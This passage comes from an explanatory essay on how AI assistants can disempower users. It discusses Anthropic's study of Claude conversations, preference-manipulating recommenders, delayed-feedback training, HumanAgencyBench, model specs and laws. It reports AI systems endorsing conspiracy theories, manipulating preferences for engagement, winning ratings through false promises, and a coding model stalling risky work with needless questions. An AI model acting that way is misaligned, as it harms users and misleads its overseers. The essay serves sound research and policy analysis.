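| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

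About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Severe cases are rare, but the researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

All these figures measure the potential for disempowerment, not actual harm. The researchers compare this potential to a doctor's. Doctors could disempower their patients because they control access to medicines and much of what patients understand about their illnesses, but good doctors don't do so.

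The researchers looked separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). Some users ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and said it didn't sound like them. They had been free not to send it, but as *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues, having the final choice about using an AI's output isn't enough to establish control over the resulting action.

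The researchers think they probably underestimated actual harm, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. Errors in the ratings could instead lead to an overestimate. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post announcing the study, suspected that the rate of false alarms alone could exceed the severe rates. When the researchers compared the ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level of each other, but a moderate case wrongly rated as severe would also be within one level. Moderate potential for reality distortion was about five times as common as severe potential, so misrating a small share of moderate cases as severe could greatly inflate the severe rate.

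### Rising rates and higher ratings

To study changes over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase.

The rise may still reflect changes in who gives feedback more than changes in how people use Claude. As models improve, fewer people have reason to complain about simple failures, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

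Users gave a higher share of thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations overall, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was below average when there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, partly because regret counted as one of those signs. Approval stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

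This fits Oberman's assumption but doesn't test it. The study compares different conversations, so it can't show whether the same person rates the same answer more highly as she comes to rely on the adviser. People may also like getting a direct answer. According to Anthropic, users in these conversations asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, usually accepted the reply, and were mostly not passive victims of manipulation. In Oberman's model the adviser builds up reliance, but many of these users seem to have relied on Claude of their own accord.

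Higher approval also doesn't necessarily mean that training makes the problem worse. The researchers wrote 360 test prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and generated up to 32 answers to each. They then used a model trained to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless to pick the best. Picking more selectively didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. This suggests that training with such a model might not strongly encourage these answers, but can't be relied on to remove them.

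### Authentic to which values?

*Who's in Charge?* defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentic to their values, or their actions don't fit those values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her to put economic growth first when she doesn't really believe in that, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

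This definition concerns how things turn out rather than what people are able to do, so it differs from both Oberman's guarantee and the information-based measures of empowerment. A prisoner can be empowered in this sense if she understands her situation and acts on her own values. So can someone who follows a kind and accurate adviser in everything, although she has almost no power left by Oberman's measure. Alice can use this definition to judge whether her assistant is harming her now, and Oberman's measure to judge how badly it could harm her if it changed.

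The researchers also argue that losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower a person. Someone with GPS loses little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. In their view, a lost skill matters only if she needed it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them.

That seems right about the stars, but the exception could cover a lot, including the debugging skills that programmers need to check AI-written code. Someone who has stopped writing her own difficult messages may not notice when a draft misrepresents her. The commenter who worried about false alarms also asked how to count good advice that slowly weakens the habit of deciding for oneself. Each conversation might look harmless, and the study didn't follow users across conversations.

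"Authentic" is the hardest word in the definition to apply, because people's values change. The researchers hold that people must discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good. But after Alice's year with the soothing assistant, ordering burgers fits the values she has now. If we judge her by the values she had in January instead, we should also judge Daniel, who taught himself to love jazz, by his earlier values and say that he acts against them whenever he goes to a jazz concert.

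*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* calls a version of this the Anchoring Problem. A personalised adviser could keep adjusting to the person its user currently hopes to become, or it could keep a fixed reference point. The definition in *Who's in Charge?* needs an answer to this problem but doesn't supply one. It would help to ask, as Ammann does, whether Alice could steer the change as it happened, but a single conversation would rarely show whether she could.

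In the week of conversations from December 2025, the researchers found no signs of actual value judgement distortion. This is one of the study's more reassuring results, but they were looking for people who recognised that something had gone wrong, and the most successful influence would prevent that recognition.

### Doing what people intend

Many researchers define a safe AI system as one that does what people intend. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that such a system could still reduce people's control over their lives, because it can affect what they intend. It may be easier to satisfy someone whose goals have become simple and predictable than to help her with difficult ones. She may not notice the change, because people can feel in control when they are not.

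In one simulation, a person repeatedly chose among four options that were equally rewarding in the long run. How much she valued each option drifted at random, and over 10,000 steps she chose all four about equally often. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it expected her to value most and slightly raised the value she placed on it. Each increase was 1/200 the size of the random influences, but she ended up choosing one option almost every time.

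Small nudges can have this effect because random influences largely cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. Ten thousand random pushes of size 1 typically produce a total drift of about 100, and the same number of nudges of size 1/200, all in one direction, produce a drift of 50. As the person comes to prefer the recommended option, the AI has more reason to recommend it again. Letting the AI see only the person's original values reduced the effect but didn't prevent it.

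The simulation shows that a helpful system could narrow someone's choices, but not that real systems do. The researchers built the nudge into the AI, and real people get bored. The other three options also remained available, so it is debatable whether the simulated user lost control or just developed a strong preference. She got more reward than she did without the AI, so the change would have looked like an improvement on a satisfaction score.

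One reader of the forum post summarising *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that people value having good options to choose from, so an AI that had properly learned human values would protect those options. The post's author replied that human values are flexible, and that an AI might sacrifice this value for others unless its designers prioritised it. The objection works as long as people still care about choosing for themselves, but it is weaker if using the AI makes them care less, because the AI would then learn that too.

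People who use chatbots often feel that they are gaining control. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, who consistently linked their continued use to greater agency. This is good evidence about why people keep using chatbots, and many of them may be right that they have gained control. But a driver who follows every navigation instruction can also feel more capable because she now gets everywhere on time, even though she no longer chooses her route.

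### When deference is reasonable

The driver may be right to stop checking. Suppose an assistant picks the faster of two routes 95% of the time and she picks it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the assistant is right about 83% of the time. Unless she can tell which disagreements it gets wrong, she will do best by always following it. Her reliance will approach 1 and she will spend less time in traffic.

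In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects the strongest form of this argument, which is that a reliable AI's answer should completely replace a person's own reasons. An AI may have missed something the person knows, but its good record can lead her to assume that it has taken everything into account. It often shows no hesitation that would warn her of a mistake. If it gives no reasons for a diagnosis, a doctor who drops her own reasoning and accepts the diagnosis no longer understands why she believes it.

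Lange proposes that people should defer to a proven system by default, but reconsider in any of four situations:

1. The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
3. An equally reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The person knows something relevant that the system probably didn't consider.

Lange thinks few current systems deserve this kind of deference, though some narrow tools for reading medical images come close. Lange also expects the four conditions to protect people's skills, because people have to stay alert. That may be too hopeful, since someone who defers by default gets little practice in spotting exceptions. The person in Oberman's example stopped checking because the assistant was usually right.

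Deferring too readily to AI may do harm beyond causing errors. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that it interferes with the autonomy of people who operate high-stakes systems and with their duty to exercise judgement. A judge who approved every sentence an AI recommended would be neglecting part of her job, even if the sentences were good.

The case for deference is strongest when someone can check the adviser's record against facts. Alice can check whether an assistant's routes are fast, and a hospital can check whether its scans are accurate. Such a record is much harder to build for advice on whether to leave a partner or how much to care about a long life, because people judge the results by values that the advice may have changed. Conversations about such questions are also more like those in which *Who's in Charge?* found the most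 potential for disempowerment.

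## How can harmful influence be limited in practice?

Users often can't tell how an assistant has changed them, so limiting its influence is mostly up to the people who train it, test it, write its rules or regulate it. All of them need information about users that is hard to get.

### Penalising changes in preferences

Shorter optimization horizons remove some incentives to change people but can create others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed keeping the long horizon and penalising the recommender for changing its users. Their method has four steps:

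1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what people picked.
2. Train a model on these records to estimate how each person's preferences develop. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to clicks, and the model looks for preferences that would explain the clicks.
3. Before releasing a new recommender, try it on simulated users. The model predicts a user's preferences, the recommender offers items, the simulated user picks one, and that pick feeds into the next prediction.
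4. Train the recommender with a penalty for moving users away from preferences that the designers consider safe.

The researchers used two safe references. One was the user's initial preferences. The other was the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random, as a stand-in for the no-AI baseline. At each step, the penalised recommender scores

uₜ·xₜ + u₀·xₜ + vₜ·xₜ,

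where xₜ is the item the user picks, uₜ her current preferences, u₀ her initial ones and vₜ those she would have had with random items. Each product is high when the item suits those preferences. A recommender that transforms someone's tastes can still do well on the first term, but it will probably lose points on the other two.

In a simulation with perfect knowledge of how users change, the average totals were:

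| Items scored by | Ordinary, short-sighted | Ordinary, long horizon | Penalised, long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. What it showed them was worth nothing by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might find hard to accept. The penalised recommender's higher sum doesn't show that users were better off, because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum.

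A real developer would have to rely on the learned model of users. For an ordinary long-horizon recommender, that model estimated the sum at 7.17, about twice the true figure of 3.36. It still ranked the penalised recommender above this manipulative one, so the developer would have made the right choice.

The researchers also designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would be advantageous. Real people's preferences depend on their beliefs about the world, which would take much more data to model. Preferences inferred from momentary clicks may not reflect a change in someone's lasting values.

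### Ignoring the reward for changing people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) removed the reward a system could gain by changing people, instead of penalising it for doing so. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily specify what it should be like and a system could easily do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are one possible example.

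Their simplest illustration has an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. To prevent this, the designers:

1. mark the person's position as delicate;
2. predict where the person would be by default, which here is on the path;
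3. score every plan as if the person were there throughout, whatever the plan would really do to them;
4. train the agent on these scores.

Pushing no longer opens the shorter route in the calculation, so the agent takes the longer one. The objective is "path-specific" because it counts only rewards that reach the agent along causal paths that avoid the delicate part of the world.

The same method would protect Bob. If the designers mark his mind as delicate and score every plan as if he stayed natural, each conspiracy theory scores −100 and the system doesn't show him any. But the agent in the example also takes the short way if the person falls into the river by accident. Similarly, a system with no incentive to convert Bob could still have an incentive to exploit his conversion. If he became a conspiracy theorist for some other reason and the system scored plans by his current state, each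 further theory would score +100 and the system would keep showing them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. They tried holding users' preferences fixed, assuming a simple pattern of drift, and predicting how preferences would develop with random recommendations. All three slowed the drift in users' interests without making the recommendations much less accurate. None stopped it, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random.

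The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence does little harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people think critically and are influenced from many directions. The experiment on X's feed gives some reason to doubt this, since people's attitudes shifted whether or not X gained anything from it.

Path-specific objectives also require designers to know what would happen if the outside world responded to the system's actions while the person's mind developed as if the system had acted differently. No experiment can create that situation for a real person. When the interaction lasts more than one step, designers need a simulator or assumptions they can't fully test.

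Later work has refined these ideas but still needs a baseline. Kanwal and Tran replaced the penalty with a limit on total influence.

### Asking for feedback later

Another remedy changes when people give feedback. Someone who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, so the assistant can raise its rating by making her too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed raters the consequences first. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model played the customer, simulating what she would buy and whether it would meet her needs, and then rated the assistant. The simulation can contain mistakes, but they don't depend on what the assistant said, so misleading anyone doesn't raise its rating.

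The researchers tested two versions of a small model on 200 people, who had to buy products that met a given requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Right after the conversation, people rated the assistant trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained on later feedback 3.69. Once they learned whether the product met the requirement, they rated them 2.65 and 3.71. With the first assistant, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% with the second.

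This is good evidence that later feedback can discourage false promises, but the researchers told participants what to want, and their mathematical model also assumes fixed preferences. Later feedback can correct mistaken beliefs about consequences. If Alice's assistant told her that a greasy meal was healthy, for example, her later feedback could expose the mistake. But when preferences are changing too, the delay gives the system more time to influence the person giving the feedback. If the assistant gradually made Alice stop caring about her health over a year, her feedback at the end of that year would reflect the preferences it had changed.

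*Who's in Charge?* suggests rewarding empowerment directly, because ratings that mostly capture momentary satisfaction may not be enough to reduce disempowerment. Developers would then have to decide how to measure empowerment, which is difficult.

### Testing assistants

Developers can also test whether a finished assistant supports people's ability to run their own lives. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour. For each kind, it used 500 messages written by one language model, and another model scored the replies by deducting points from ten.

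| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
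| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

A model could do well on one behaviour and badly on another. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, because they often steered users away from unusual values they held. Newer models weren't always better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. But the newest models in the study asked clarifying questions far more often than most older ones. All the models tested, including GPT-5, are now well behind the latest ones, so the scores are a poor guide to current products.

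People can also disagree about what counts as supporting someone's agency. An experienced user may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question. When 468 people marked some of the same replies, they often disagreed, though the marking model's marks agreed moderately well with their average.

The tests are best at catching obvious problems in a single reply. They can't detect influence that builds up over months, and the learning test covers only students who have asked not to be given the answer. Students who just want the answer may be at greater risk of losing practice. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to train models to raise these scores. One reason for caution is that Cursor's coding model had already learned to put off risky work by asking questions.

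### Taking the assistant away

Researchers have to test users to find out how an assistant affects them. A company could withdraw the assistant from a random group of volunteers, as in the two-week experiment on giving up AI, and measure what they can do alone.

Withdrawing the assistant doesn't by itself recover the no-AI baseline, though. It would show that Alice now needs 90 minutes to write her weekly report alone, but not that she would still need only 60 if she had never had the assistant.

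To measure the assistant's effect, the company needs to compare its users with similar people who haven't started using it. It could give new customers access at randomly chosen dates, then time everyone on the same task without AI just before the last group joins. If people who had used the assistant for a year took 90 minutes and those still waiting took 60, the 30-minute difference would show how much skill the users had lost. The same design could measure changes in values.

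Randomly delaying customers' access to an assistant has practical weaknesses. Skills may take longer to fade than customers are willing to wait, and people on the waiting list can use a competitor's assistant. Random delays would therefore work best for a new kind of product, before most people have tried anything similar.

### What developers ask of their models

Companies also publish rules for how their models should treat users. OpenAI revised its main document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. It announced the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* and now organises the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the two that matter most here. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Faithfulness to human intent,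 which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.

A model that reasons carefully about what matters to Alice might put its own judgment above hers. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI wants its model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. If Alice is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company's models chose which instructions to obey based on their own views of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale.

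The new rules cover a case much like Alice's. According to the blogger thezvi, if a user has told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse and then asks for a lava cake, the model should check with her first. If she says she wants the cake anyway, the model should order it. Thezvi would like people to be able to make such instructions more binding, or at least considerably harder to override.

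OpenAI's rule is close to what a sensible friend might do, and it works well for a passing craving. It helps less when the assistant has spent a year soothing Alice's worries. She would then cancel her old instruction explicitly, and under the rule the model should obey, regardless of how she came to change her mind.

Other rules limit what a model may infer about its user. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of someone comparing job offers. The model may use her earlier remark that she likes predictable hours, provided it states that assumption and lets her correct it. This could help when an assistant's picture of its user is out of date. The model also shouldn't slant its answers just because it thinks the user would like that.

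Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals with dependence more directly. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good rather than because they feel compelled.

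To apply the test of reflective endorsement, Claude would have to judge whether it had helped cause Alice's approval of her new habits, often without any record of what she was like before.

Both documents describe only how the companies want their models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully reflect the new rules. The scores in *HumanAgencyBench* and the Claude conversations analysed in *Who's in Charge?* predate both documents, so they can't show whether the rules have made a difference, but researchers could repeat both studies to find out.

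### What the law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that manipulate people. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they meet further conditions:

- They have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
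- They lead someone to take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5 could cover slow change. A distorting effect is enough even if nobody intended it, and the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, mention harms that build up over time. But it would be hard to show that an assistant used a "purposefully manipulative" technique if its training happened to favour soothing replies. A regulator would also have to show that Alice would have decided differently without those replies, which requires an estimate of the no-AI baseline. If the assistant told her nothing false and she could still explain the risks of her diet, Article 5 probably wouldn't apply. The case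 would be stronger if the assistant had hidden her doctor's warning from her.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is narrower and easier to apply. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

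These duties mostly concern particular moments, such as a crisis or a long session, and do little about gradual attachment. In the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, people knew they were talking to AI, and some still came to want it more while liking it less. An earlier draft of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more. This requirement came closest to addressing slow change, but legislators removed it before passing the bill.

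### Influence that people ask for

Teachers and therapists change people's preferences as part of their work, so a stricter rule that forbade AI systems from doing so at all could forbid too much. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies expect schools to develop values such as fairness and tolerance, and health services to discourage smoking. The AI Act's recitals accordingly exempt lawful psychological treatment from the ban on manipulation.

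The penalty designed by Carroll and colleagues shows how a general rule can go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student values a football video at 5 and a chemistry video at 1. A term of good chemistry videos would raise the value she gives chemistry to 8, while random videos would change nothing. The penalised objective adds the value she would give a video after the recommendations, the value she gives it now, and the value she would give it after random videos. Football scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 and chemistry 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, so the recommender would keep showing her football. If the videos promoted gambling instead of chemistry, the numbers could be the same, and the penalty would be welcome.

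One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the person requested the change. A student who enrols in a chemistry course has asked to learn chemistry and perhaps to come to enjoy it. Alice asked for help with eating well, so she agreed to reminders about salad but not to a year of reassurance about burgers. Developers could record such requests and relax the limits on influence only for those changes.

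But people can't foresee everything they are agreeing to. Elsa may have gone to her first cult meetings freely, and a user may ask a companion chatbot to help her feel less lonely. The user's request would justify some influence at first, but it would be a weak excuse six months later if she had stopped seeing her friends. She would need regular chances to reconsider, preferably with someone other than the chatbot.
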